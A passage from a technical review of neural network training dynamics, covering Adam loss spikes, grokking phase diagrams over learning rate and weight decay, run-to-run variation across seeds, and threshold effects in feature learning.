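The precision test rules out a failure like the time-bomb spike as the main cause. The success of a lower β₂ suggests Adam's lag, but the evidence is imperfect because MIST used LAMB, a relative of Adam designed for large batches, and the remedy combined a lower β₂ with another change. In the cycle that Bai and colleagues describe, the loss recovers once ν has caught up, but MIST's loss stayed high. The lag might explain how such a spike begins, but not why the network cannot recover, which Wadell and colleagues suspect is due to damage to the weight matrices in the middle of the network.

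The other sweeps, over learning rate and batch size, are less useful for identifying the cause. A much lower learning rate would help against nearly any of these mechanisms. Batch size is unreliable evidence because the vision-language models had more spikes with larger batches, while MIST had earlier spikes with smaller ones.

### Which spikes bifurcation analysis describes

An Adam spike starts much like a textbook flip bifurcation with a known threshold. But the parameter that drives the crossing is ν, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which training itself changes and which also ends the instability. A quadratic loss does not limit the oscillation, so the size of the spike depends on how far the gradient had fallen below √ν beforehand, which cannot be determined from the threshold. Growing attention scores may cause a similar crossing by raising the curvature, but the analysis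 gives no separate threshold for that case.

Measures of sharpness cannot detect the logit drift behind late divergence from rounding. When all the logits drift together, the exact loss does not change, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The drift would show up in the size of the average logit relative to the spread of the logits.

With heavy-tailed data, stability analysis gives the learning rate at which the model diverges. Spikes at lower learning rates occur by chance, so one can at best estimate their probability.

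Changing one setting at a time can narrow down the cause of a spike. If an FP32 output head prevents a failure that otherwise recurs with every seed, rounding in the head is the likely cause. Preventing spikes by lowering β₂ is less conclusive because it fits two explanations. Bai and colleagues lowered β₂ to prevent spikes they attribute to Adam's lag, while Tian and Paquette raised it to create spikes they attribute to heavy-tailed data.

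## Grokking as a function of learning rate and weight decay

Unlike a loss spike, grokking hardly shows on the training curve, because the training loss is already low when performance on held-out data finally improves. The learning rate and weight decay strongly affect how long this improvement takes, and several groups have mapped the outcomes as phase diagrams.

### Modular arithmetic and the first phase diagrams

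Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered the effect in small transformers that learned arithmetic with remainders. One task was addition modulo 97, where 60 + 50 gives 13, the remainder when 110 is divided by 97. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible sums and must predict the rest. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network can learn how the numbers are related only from the examples.

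The most extreme case of delayed generalization was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 updates, but its accuracy on the held-out half stayed close to chance until about update 100,000 and was nearly perfect only around update 1,000,000. Less training data meant a longer delay. In a task about combining permutations, with 25 to 30 percent of the table used for training, removing another 1 percent of the table increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data to generalize as it did with most of the other changes tested. The learning rate had to fall within a range whose upper end was about ten times its lower end.

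The change inside the network is more gradual than the jump in accuracy. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, traced a trained transformer's answers to a circuit built from sine and cosine waves. The circuit forms while held-out accuracy is still low, and weight decay then removes the weights that stored individual answers.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) drew the first phase diagrams of grokking. Their toy network represents each number as a trainable vector, adds two of these vectors and passes the sum to a decoder. Suppose the vectors are evenly spaced along a line and the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14. The vectors for 5 and 9 then have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, so the decoder gives 14 for 5 + 9 without having seen that example. For the numbers 0 to 9, the training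 set must include about 40 percent of the possible sums to force this even spacing.

They varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and found four phases:

- Comprehension: accuracy on training and held-out data rises at about the same time.
- Grokking: held-out accuracy rises much later.
- Memorization: only training accuracy rises.
- Confusion: neither rises.

The grokking phase lies between the comprehension and memorization phases, so better choices of learning rate and weight decay can remove the delay in generalization. These phase maps are empirical and include no formula for the boundaries.

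### The error that weight decay leaves behind

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive such formulas. They describe a network by its neural tangent kernel, which measures how a small correction to one training output changes all the others. Each eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the training examples. In modular addition, the useful patterns are waves. The eigenvalue Λ of each eigenvector is how fast training can correct errors in that pattern.

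The theory covers a network with one hidden layer and no biases, trained on squared error with full-batch gradient descent. Let y be the size of the target along one useful pattern and r the remaining error, output minus target. Approximately,

dr/dt = −(Λ + 2λ_W) r − 2λ_W y

dΛ/dt = −ar − 2λ_W Λ

One update takes η units of time. Λ includes the constant that multiplies the squared error in the loss, and *a* measures how strongly the remaining error changes the kernel.

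The term −Λr is ordinary error correction. Weight decay contributes the other terms in the first equation, because shrinking the weights also shrinks the output. The two effects balance at

r = −2λ_W y / (Λ + 2λ_W)

The error therefore never reaches zero. With λ_W = 0.001, the remaining error is 2 percent of the target for a pattern with Λ = 0.1 and half the target for one with Λ = 0.002. This fraction is largest for patterns that the network represents poorly. The network can still classify every training example correctly, since the correct output only has to be larger than the others.

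This leftover error then changes the kernel. It is negative, so if a is positive, the term −ar strengthens the useful pattern while weight decay weakens it. Putting the balanced error into the second equation gives

dΛ/dt = 2λ_W [ay/(Λ + 2λ_W) − Λ]

Because of the factor λ_W in front, feature learning after the fit takes on the order of 1/λ_W units of time, or 1/(ηλ_W) updates. At weak decay, doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay should therefore halve the delay in updates.

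Accuracy can jump even when Λ grows smoothly. A held-out prediction becomes correct only when the correct output exceeds the largest incorrect one, and if this happens at similar values of Λ for many examples, their predictions become correct at nearly the same time. A sudden rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the weights.

The derivation assumes that a is positive and roughly constant, and that the pattern develops independently of the others. Pracher and colleagues infer the sign of a from the way useful patterns strengthen in real networks, rather than deriving it.

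### Four boundaries

Let Λ₀ be the strength of the useful pattern just after the network fits the training data, Λ_g the strength needed to generalize, and T the number of updates in the run. The same equations give four conditions for grokking.

A run must last long enough for Λ to grow from Λ₀ to Λ_g. When weight decay is weak, the number of updates this takes is about

(1/4ηλ_W) ln[(ay − Λ₀²)/(ay − Λ_g²)]

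Shorter runs end in memorization. On a map of η against λ_W, this boundary is the curve on which ηλ_W T equals a constant.

The useful pattern must also be able to reach Λ_g. Λ stops growing at √(λ_W² + ay) − λ_W, which falls as weight decay increases. If λ_W is above (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g), Λ never reaches the threshold, however long training continues. As λ_W approaches this cutoff from below, Λ nears the threshold more slowly, so the required learning rate rises steeply.

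Even stronger weight decay prevents the network from fitting the training data, because the output reaches only a fraction Λ/(Λ + 2λ_W) of its target. If a correct fit requires reaching 90 percent of the target, λ_W can be at most Λ/18 for the patterns that matter.

The fourth condition is the usual stability limit, with the kernel in place of the Hessian. It requires η to be below 2/(Λ_max + 2λ_W), where Λ_max is the kernel's largest eigenvalue.

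### The two grids of networks

To test the boundaries, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 one-hidden-layer networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays. Every run started from the same initial weights and lasted 24,000 updates. As expected, networks memorized the training data where ηλ_W was small, grokked at larger values, and failed at strong weight decay or high learning rates. Some of the failed networks fitted the training data and then lost the fit. In one, training accuracy peaked at 95 percent and ended at 20 percent.

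The theory determined the shapes of the boundaries, but the experiments determined their positions:

| Boundary | Shape from the theory | How Pracher and colleagues placed it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | η proportional to 1/λ_W, turning upward at strong decay | fitted four numbers to 53 points on the observed boundary |
| Features too weak | vertical line | calculated from that fit, at λ_W = 0.0007 |
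| Training data not fitted | vertical line | matched to the observed boundary, at λ_W ≈ 0.00084 |
| Unstable steps | nearly horizontal line at weak decay | matched to the observed boundary, at η ≈ 19 |

The fitted numbers are hard to interpret physically. They imply that Λ grows by only 0.03 percent between fitting and generalization, at 4 percent of the speed in the equations. Pracher and colleagues treat them as effective values and do not claim that they measure the kernel. The cutoff of 0.0007 is also the upper end of the range they used for the fit, so it may partly reflect that choice.

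The timing of grokking is a better test because it involved no fitted curve. Among networks that grokked, the number of updates until held-out accuracy first reached 10 percent was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ_W).

The second grid covered 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays, with a one-block transformer trained for 60,000 updates at each of the 1,890 combinations. Attention, biases and normalization all break the theory's assumptions, but the map looked similar and the timing followed the same rule. For this grid, Pracher and colleagues fitted only the inverse curve separating memorization from grokking. In the runs that grokked, the product of η, λ_W and the number of updates needed to reach 80 percent held-out accuracy had a median of 0.92.

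For a similar run with η = 1 and λ_W = 0.0001, generalization should take about 0.92/0.0001, or 9,200 updates. Halving the weight decay should double this to 18,400. A learning rate of 1 is not extreme here, because averaging the loss over thousands of outputs makes the gradients small. The constant is specific to this task and network, and it excludes any run that would have needed more than 60,000 updates. In the first grid, the product at the boundary between memorization and grokking was about 2.6.

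### The same delay without feature learning

A linear model with fixed features can also produce a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ_W), so such a delay does not prove that a network is learning features. If the model has more weights than the training data can determine, the gradient does not change some combinations of weights. Only weight decay changes them, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ_W at each update. If these combinations start out large, the model predicts poorly on new inputs until they shrink. Shrinking them tenfold takes about 2.3/(ηλ_W) updates, or 23,000 at η = 1 and λ_W = 0.0001, however quickly the model fits its training data.

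Pracher and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a proof of grokking in ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay). Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers or learned features. They induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

Evidence for feature learning in neural networks therefore has to come from the kernel itself. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues saw the wave patterns in the kernel sharpen between updates 3,000 and 20,000, much of it after training accuracy had leveled off. They then trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same data and initial weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel toward that of an already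 trained network. After that, both trained in the same way. The networks with the penalty reached 50 percent held-out accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. This is good evidence that the kernel affects the delay, although the penalty changed many patterns at once and may have acted in other ways.

### A critical weight decay or a training deadline

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, proposes a true threshold in weight decay. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division, using AdamW, the version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. The experiments covered 384 settings, with up to 150,000 updates each. Nearly all networks grokked when λ_W was at least 1.0, but fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is a stable fixed point below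 a critical weight decay of about 1.0, in which case longer training would not make a network that has memorized generalize.

Kataria's own repeated runs contradict the strict claim that memorization is stable whenever λ_W is below 1.0. One setting with λ_W = 0.1 grokked after about 13,000 updates on average, and several with λ_W = 0.3 took between 1,000 and 11,000. Also, with a limit of 150,000 updates, the experiments can't show whether a network will never generalize or just needs more updates, such as 200,000.

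Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, gave slower runs more time. Transformers learned modular addition and multiplication together, with AdamW at η = 0.001. The table shows when they grokked addition, averaged over three seeds:

| λ_W | Updates until grokking | ηλ_W × updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
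| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | never, within the limit | – |

The product in the last column varies by a factor of only 1.6 over a tenfold range of weight decay. If Xu had stopped every run at 20,000 updates, the critical weight decay would have appeared to lie between 0.3 and 0.5. With a limit of 120,000 updates, every nonzero weight decay in the table would have led to grokking. The apparent threshold therefore depends on when training stops, whereas a bifurcation would occur at the same weight decay however long the runs were.

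Xu nevertheless suggests a critical weight decay near 0.3, partly because the most negative curvature of the loss changed strongly with weight decay above that value and much less below it. Training may really follow a different path above 0.3, but networks generalized both above and below it.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) puts the boundary far lower. In 210 runs of a small transformer with AdamW, the chance of grokking crossed one half at λ_W ≈ 0.016. Verma also derives an approximate formula that makes this threshold inversely proportional to the length of the run. A fitted constant in the formula varies between seeds, giving thresholds from 0.012 to 0.028. The three proposed critical values, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.016, span a factor of about 60. The networks and data also differ, but such a spread is easier to explain if each value depends on when the experimenter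 stopped training.

A comparison in Verma's paper is also evidence against a high critical value. Suppose training minimizes the loss plus λ_W times a measure of complexity, and the memorizing solution is more complex than the generalizing one. Memorization then gives a lower total only when λ_W is below the difference in training loss divided by the difference in complexity. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, this threshold is zero, and any weight decay favors generalization. A network could still get stuck at a memorizing solution, but only if that solution is a local minimum.

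Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) treat grokking as a first-order transition in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. In such a transition, like the freezing of water, two states can persist under the same conditions, and the system jumps from one to the other. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the model of Rubin et al. has one minimum for memorization and one for generalization, which exchange stability as regularization or training time increases, and it shows hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on which state the system was in before.

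The equations of Pracher and colleagues have no such competition. For each useful pattern, they have one equilibrium with positive Λ, which is always stable, so a network that has only memorized is still moving toward it. Even the upper cutoff on weight decay is not a bifurcation in this model, because the equilibrium only falls below the strength needed to generalize. Stability changes only at the learning rate's stability limit.

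Two experiments could help decide between these accounts. The first is to repeat a whole grid with runs ten times as long. A boundary caused by a deadline should then move tenfold, while one caused by a bifurcation should stay where it was. The second is to lower the weight decay of a network that has already generalized to a value at which new networks only memorize. If both states are stable at that value, the network could keep generalizing indefinitely while a new one stayed stuck. Xu's runs come closest to the first experiment and favor a deadline, at least for weight decays of 0.1 and above.

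The deadline account has trouble explaining grokking without weight decay. It predicts an infinite delay in that case, and Xu's networks indeed never grokked in runs of up to 250,000 updates. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the million-update run that made grokking famous. Something else must have led that network to grok, perhaps the loss spikes that Adam can cause late in training.

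### How well the delay can be forecast

Kataria fitted a formula in which the time to generalization scales with the learning rate as η^(−0.50) and with the weight decay as λ_W^(−0.64). Doubling the weight decay therefore cuts the time by 36 percent, compared with 50 percent in the theory. Part of the gap may arise because Kataria measured time from the first update, which includes the time taken to fit the training data, and excluded runs that had not grokked by the limit, which were mostly slow runs at weak decay. The amount of data had a larger effect than any other setting, and doubling it cut the time to about a quarter.

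With terms for interactions between settings, the formula could forecast runs in which one setting had a value left out of the fit. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, and a tenth were off by a factor of more than 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting. That is accurate enough to plan an experiment on the same task. Forecasts for a new task require at least one run that groks, because the product of η, λ_W and the delay ranges from about 1 in Pracher and colleagues' transformers to more than 20 in some of Xu's runs with three tasks.

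Measurements during a run can add to such a forecast. Kataria tracked the overall size of the weights in 20 runs. In the 14 that had a real delay, the weights shrank between fitting and generalization, to a median of 42 percent of their earlier size. Their size at the time of fitting did not predict the delay, but networks whose weights shrank faster generalized sooner. Xu measured how much the result of two updates depends on their order. This quantity rose before generalization in all 42 cases tested. It is a poor guide to how much longer a run will take, though, because the average timing of the rise varied from the first 3 percent of the wait to the last 5 percent, depending on the weight decay and the number of tasks.

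### Weight-decay regimes and late collapse

On Verma's map, training fails when weight decay is either too low or too high. Below about 0.016, almost no network generalized in the time allowed. Between 0.1 and 2.0, nearly all did, and the delay fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At 10, all the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, produced identical patterns, and the network learned nothing useful. The lower boundary depends on the architecture. In similar sweeps, it was 0.014 for Mamba, 0.037 for an LSTM (an older type of sequence model) and 0.051 for a plain multilayer network.

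Generalization does not always last. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, with five seeds at each of four weight decays:

| λ_W | Runs that still generalized at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

In one of the failed runs, held-out accuracy fell to 46 percent. Verma concludes that collapse is concentrated at higher weight decay, but with five runs per setting, the difference between all five runs surviving and three surviving could easily be chance. It is clearer that runs with identical settings ended differently depending on the seed. Pracher and colleagues' theory does not account for this kind of collapse, since it treats the generalizing state as stable.

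Verma looked for a warning sign in the attention heads that would take little compute to track. The heads' average similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held steady. Tracking this and a related measure added about 3 percent to the running time. To see whether such measures could predict the long-run outcome, Verma trained a classifier on data from epoch 1,000 of 998 runs and tested it on 50 new runs at other weight decays. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, below the 0.85 that Verma had set in advance as the standard for a useful predictor. The most informative inputs were the weight decay and the size of the weights.

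### Beyond small algorithmic tasks

Even on modular addition, whether the same settings lead to grokking can depend on how the data are split. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, always put a + b and b + a in the same half of the data. With the same transformer, settings and number of training examples as before, held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. A random training half contains at least one order of about 75 percent of the pairs, while theirs contains only 50 percent of the pairs, so it carries less information about the task.

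Tian and colleagues describe the absence of grokking in this case as stable. But this isn't a general rule, because Pracher and colleagues used each pair in only one order, trained on half of the pairs, and still saw grokking in a different network. The transformer may have needed more time, since the delay grows steeply as data become scarce.

Tian and colleagues mapped the effects of learning rate and weight decay on a harder task, computing remainders of powers, at seven increasing dataset sizes. As the data grew, fewer settings led to memorization, until none did, and other settings began to make the model generalize quickly. Tian and colleagues therefore interpret both grokking and memorization as signs that the data contain too little information for the size of the model. On this view, a large model trained on enough varied data would have no long delay for weight decay to shorten.

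Grokking can occur in other kinds of data, but experimenters usually have to create the conditions for it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. Tian and colleagues describe a later replication on MNIST that used only 1,000 training images and multiplied the initial weights by nine.

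The maps of learning rate and weight decay described here all come from small algorithmic tasks, and Verma makes no claim about language models. The boundaries on these maps may not carry over even to a larger network on the same task. At a weight decay of 1.0, Verma's transformer with 0.82 million parameters generalized reliably, while one with 85 million had collapsed by epoch 3,000.

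## When the same settings produce different learned behavior

Four of Verma's 20 long grokking runs lost their ability to generalize, while other runs with the same settings kept it. A phase diagram can't separate such runs, because they occupy the same point on it. How far they differ also depends on what one measures, since two runs can reach almost the same loss even if only one has learned a particular skill.

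### Sensitivity to a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how small a difference between two runs can be and still lead to different networks. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it and changed the copy slightly. Both versions then trained to the end on the same minibatches in the same order, so nothing else differed. The main experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, with SGD on CIFAR-10. They compared the finished networks in four ways:

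- The distance between their weights.
- The loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. A high barrier means that the runs ended in different valleys.
- The barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, since reordering does not change what a network computes.
- The difference between their internal responses to the same images.

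At initialization, a change only 0.01 percent as large as the initial weights led to a high barrier, and changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect only 0.5 percent of the way through training, when the learning rate was still warming up. Halfway through, it took a change about 10 percent as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier.

Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions. Averaging the outputs of two networks also raised test accuracy more when their internal responses differed more, which suggests they made different mistakes. Yet their overall training and test performance was similar, so accuracy was predictable even though the answers to individual images were not.

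Longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all reduced the sensitivity, while Adam and weight decay increased it. Combining the wide network with a warmup ten times as long reduced it further but did not remove the sensitivity at initialization. Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over the whole run. The exponential separation that Danovski and colleagues measured early in training may therefore be a poor predictor of how much the finished networks will differ.

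Pretrained networks tolerated far larger changes than randomly initialized ones. But in language models, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning more sensitive. On two language tasks, BERT models pretrained for 2 million updates had higher barriers than those pretrained for 20,000 or 200,000.

### Low learning rates can preserve initial differences

Lowering the learning rate makes the loss smoother, but it can make the result depend more on the initial weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) multiplied the random initial weights of a nine-layer residual network by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They trained each version on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001. With batches of 128, all of them fitted more than 99.5 percent of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 percent for the smallest initial weights to 58.6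 percent for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed this spread.

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how much a network has forgotten. For SGD without weight decay, they propose the sum of η²/b over all updates, where b is the batch size. For the same number of epochs, a learning rate ten times as high multiplies this sum by 100. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 multiplies it by 64, because there are eight times as many updates and each counts eight times as much. Sorting their results by this sum gives a fairly consistent trend:

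| Learning rate | Batch size | Relative size of the sum | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

The 5,000-epoch run increased the sum only 17-fold, which is consistent with its small effect. Weight decay removes the dependence faster. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, the spread was 0.3 points at both batch sizes. Adam, AdamW and Muon had spreads of 4 to 5 points at batch size 128, even at the low learning rate. A standard SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation had no measurable spread.

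Adam and weight decay thus made accuracy depend less on the initial weights here, although they increased sensitivity in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. The two findings are compatible because runs can end in different valleys and still be equally accurate. The spread also measures the effect, averaged over ten seeds, of a setting that people normally hold fixed, rather than chance variation between runs.

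### Smooth losses and two-peaked skills

Networks with similar accuracy on familiar kinds of data can differ more on unfamiliar kinds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40, so a network could pass only if its method worked on numbers longer than those in training.

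The smallest networks all failed. At intermediate sizes, scores fell into two groups, successes and failures. The first highly successful runs appeared abruptly, at two attention heads per layer or at three layers, but the share of successful runs then rose gradually with size.

Some researchers hold that language models gain certain abilities suddenly at a particular size. Others attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. Zhao and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which the probability of learning a skill changes gradually, but the model in each training run either learns it or does not.

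Suppose models of four increasing sizes succeed with probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. An experimenter who trains one model per size has a 54 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump could come at any of the three steps in size, so the experimenter would learn little from its position about the size a model needs.

All-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the two groups. They remained when Zhao and colleagues instead scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its symbols, a measure that changes smoothly as a network improves.

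Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output head. They then retrained it with 80 seeds on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the data, however, the models split into a group with test accuracy near zero and a group at 25 percent or above. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. With more than 20 percent MMLU data, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or higher.

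A grammar task shows more clearly that networks with equal performance can behave differently. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main one. Both work for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but only the second works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Networks that follow either rule score nearly perfectly on new examples that fit both. On sentences that distinguish the rules, most of the six-layer networks scored 100 percent and some scored zero, depending only on the seed.

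These experiments do not show how common two-peaked skills are in ordinary pretraining. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, and finds that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that, across five seeds of a small language model, the standard deviation was 0.01 for loss on web text and 0.17 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Results on specific tasks can therefore vary more across seeds than general text prediction does, without splitting into two groups.

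### Two outcomes in a computer-use agent

Two-peaked outcomes may also occur when fine-tuning larger models. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots. In the hardest case they analyzed for run-to-run variation, the model had to click a filter for remote jobs, which it had wrongly treated as already on. They scored each run by how often the model made the right click on screenshots from new attempts. The scores clustered near 0.09 in four of the ten runs and near 0.80 in the other six.

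Ten runs are weak evidence for two peaks. The dip test, which checks whether data could come from a distribution with a single peak, gave p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A model with two bell curves fit better than a model with one, but 40 percent of ten runs is only four runs, so the positions and shares of the peaks are uncertain.

The large variation itself is better established. In a separate experiment with three sets of training data and eight seeds, the choice of data accounted for 48 percent of the variance and the seed for about 10 percent. Most of the remaining variance came from neither. Retraining one configuration unchanged gave a score of 0.05 the first time and 0.86 the second, so fixing the seed would not make the result repeatable. Small rounding differences between runs are one possible cause, since a tiny change to the weights can sometimes alter the outcome.

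The variation also depended on the skill and the model. The same 35-billion-parameter model learned to stop after completing an order, scoring 0.97 with little difference between seeds. A smaller model learned the filter click much more reliably. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar contrast across three fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent.

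### A learning rate that determines which feature a network learns

In a few simple models, theory can link a threshold in the settings to what the network learns. In the two-weight example of Chemnitz and colleagues, the stability limit affected the final weights but not the learned function. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a small network in which the limit affects both.

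Each input consists of d numbers. All contain noise, and one also contains a signal whose sign is the correct label. The network adds a shared bias b to each number and to its negative, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With b = 0, noise from all d numbers gets through. If b is negative, only values larger than −b get through, which filters out much of the noise. Ahn and colleagues call a neuron with such a bias a threshold neuron.

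They approximate early training with two variables, the bias b and a quantity A, which is d times the sum of the two output weights. In this approximation, the loss is lowest whenever A is zero, whatever the bias. Close to A = 0, each update multiplies A by

1 − ½ηd²g(b)²

where g(b) is the average output of the ReLU on pure noise. At b = 0, g² is 1/2π, so the curvature is d²/4π. Setting this equal to the stability limit, 2/η, gives the critical learning rate

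η = 8π/d²

For d = 200, this threshold is about 0.00063. Below it, A settles at zero before the bias has moved much, so the network never learns to filter the noise. Above it, A oscillates, and every swing lowers the bias. This reduces g(b), and with it the curvature, until the curvature falls below 2/η and the oscillation stops. At η = 10π/d², for example, the final bias is below −0.087. This resembles self-stabilization, except that the flatter region also contains a more useful function.

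In experiments on the original network, the bias changed sharply near the predicted learning rate, and test accuracy increased at higher rates. Ahn and colleagues held the product of learning rate and number of updates constant, so the runs at higher rates did not get more effective training time. A practitioner who chose the run with the smoothest loss would have missed the useful feature.

The proof covers only the two-variable approximation. The evidence is experimental for a network that must learn the relevant directions and for a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. Both showed an uneven loss and a falling bias at large learning rates, but there is no formula for the threshold.

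### A bifurcation theory of concept emergence

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a more general sign that a network has begun to form concepts. A separate probe fits several bell-shaped clusters of equal width to the network's internal outputs z, without affecting training. Its precision, β, is the inverse of the clusters' variance. The critical value is

β_c = 1/λ_max(Cov z)

where λ_max is the largest variance of z in any direction, not the sharpness of the training loss. If that variance is 4, β_c is 0.25. Clusters with a variance above 4 are broad enough to cover the data while all centered on its mean. Once their variance falls below 4, this arrangement becomes unstable and the centers move apart. The change is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one stable state gives way to two. Yang takes β/β_c = 1 as the point where distinct groups can begin to form.

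The bifurcation happens in the probe, not in the network's own update rule, and grokking experiments suggest it may reveal little about the network's behavior. Yang trained transformers on modular addition in five settings with three seeds each. The ratio passed 1 within the first 60 updates in all 15 runs. With a weight decay of 1.0 and modulus 97, the networks generalized after about 8,900 updates. Without weight decay, none generalized within 50,000 updates, although their ratio ended higher than in the runs that grokked.

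Yang proposes that the crossing makes the undivided state unstable, while weight decay controls how long the network takes to leave it. The delay was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, as in Xu's runs, so the training-deadline account explains it without invoking this bifurcation.

The "lottery" concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into many separate features. Yang measured a feature's purity as the share of the 100 tokens that activated it most that belonged to the most common part of speech among them. Features in the top tenth after 1,000 of 20,000 updates ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth. The correlation between early and final rankings was near zero before update 200 and reached 0.41 at update 1,000.

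This is a useful early forecast, and the three seeds gave similar averages. But it comes from ranking the features by purity, not from β/β_c, and measuring purity requires part-of-speech labels. Features that improve gradually, without any bifurcation, would also keep some of their early ranking.

### Chaotic training and generalization

A chaotic run with a constant learning rate does not settle on one network, so a theory of its test performance has to cover all the networks it may visit. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, do this with a random attractor, the set of networks that training approaches from every starting point after a very long time, given a particular sequence of minibatches. In chaotic training, this set is often a fractal.

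To measure its complexity, they use the rates at which an update stretches or shrinks small deviations in different directions. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the logarithms of the stretching factors, each taken at its largest value on the attractor and averaged over minibatches. If j is the largest number of these rates whose sum is not negative, the sharpness dimension is

j + (s₁ + … + sⱼ)/|sⱼ₊₁|

If the rates are 0.10, 0.02, −0.03 and −0.20, the first three add up to 0.09 and all four add up to −0.11, so the dimension is 3 + 0.09/0.20 = 3.45.

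Tuci and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data for every network on the attractor. The main term grows with the square root of the dimension divided by the number of training examples. The dimension can be much smaller than the number of weights, so a network with many weights can still generalize when training is chaotic.

The bound is probably too loose to predict the gap for a real network. Its main term is 2B√(4D ln(1/δ)/n), where B is the highest possible loss, D the dimension, n the number of examples and δ a small resolution. With D = 1,000, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, this term equals 1.1B, which is larger than any possible gap. The theorem also assumes smooth updates, which ReLU networks do not have.

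The dimension worked better for comparing runs. Across 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, it tracked the generalization gap of a small MNIST network more closely than the other measures tested. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, estimates of the dimension generally rose with the gap. Under AdamW, ordinary sharpness correlated strongly and negatively with the gap, so sharper networks tended to generalize better.

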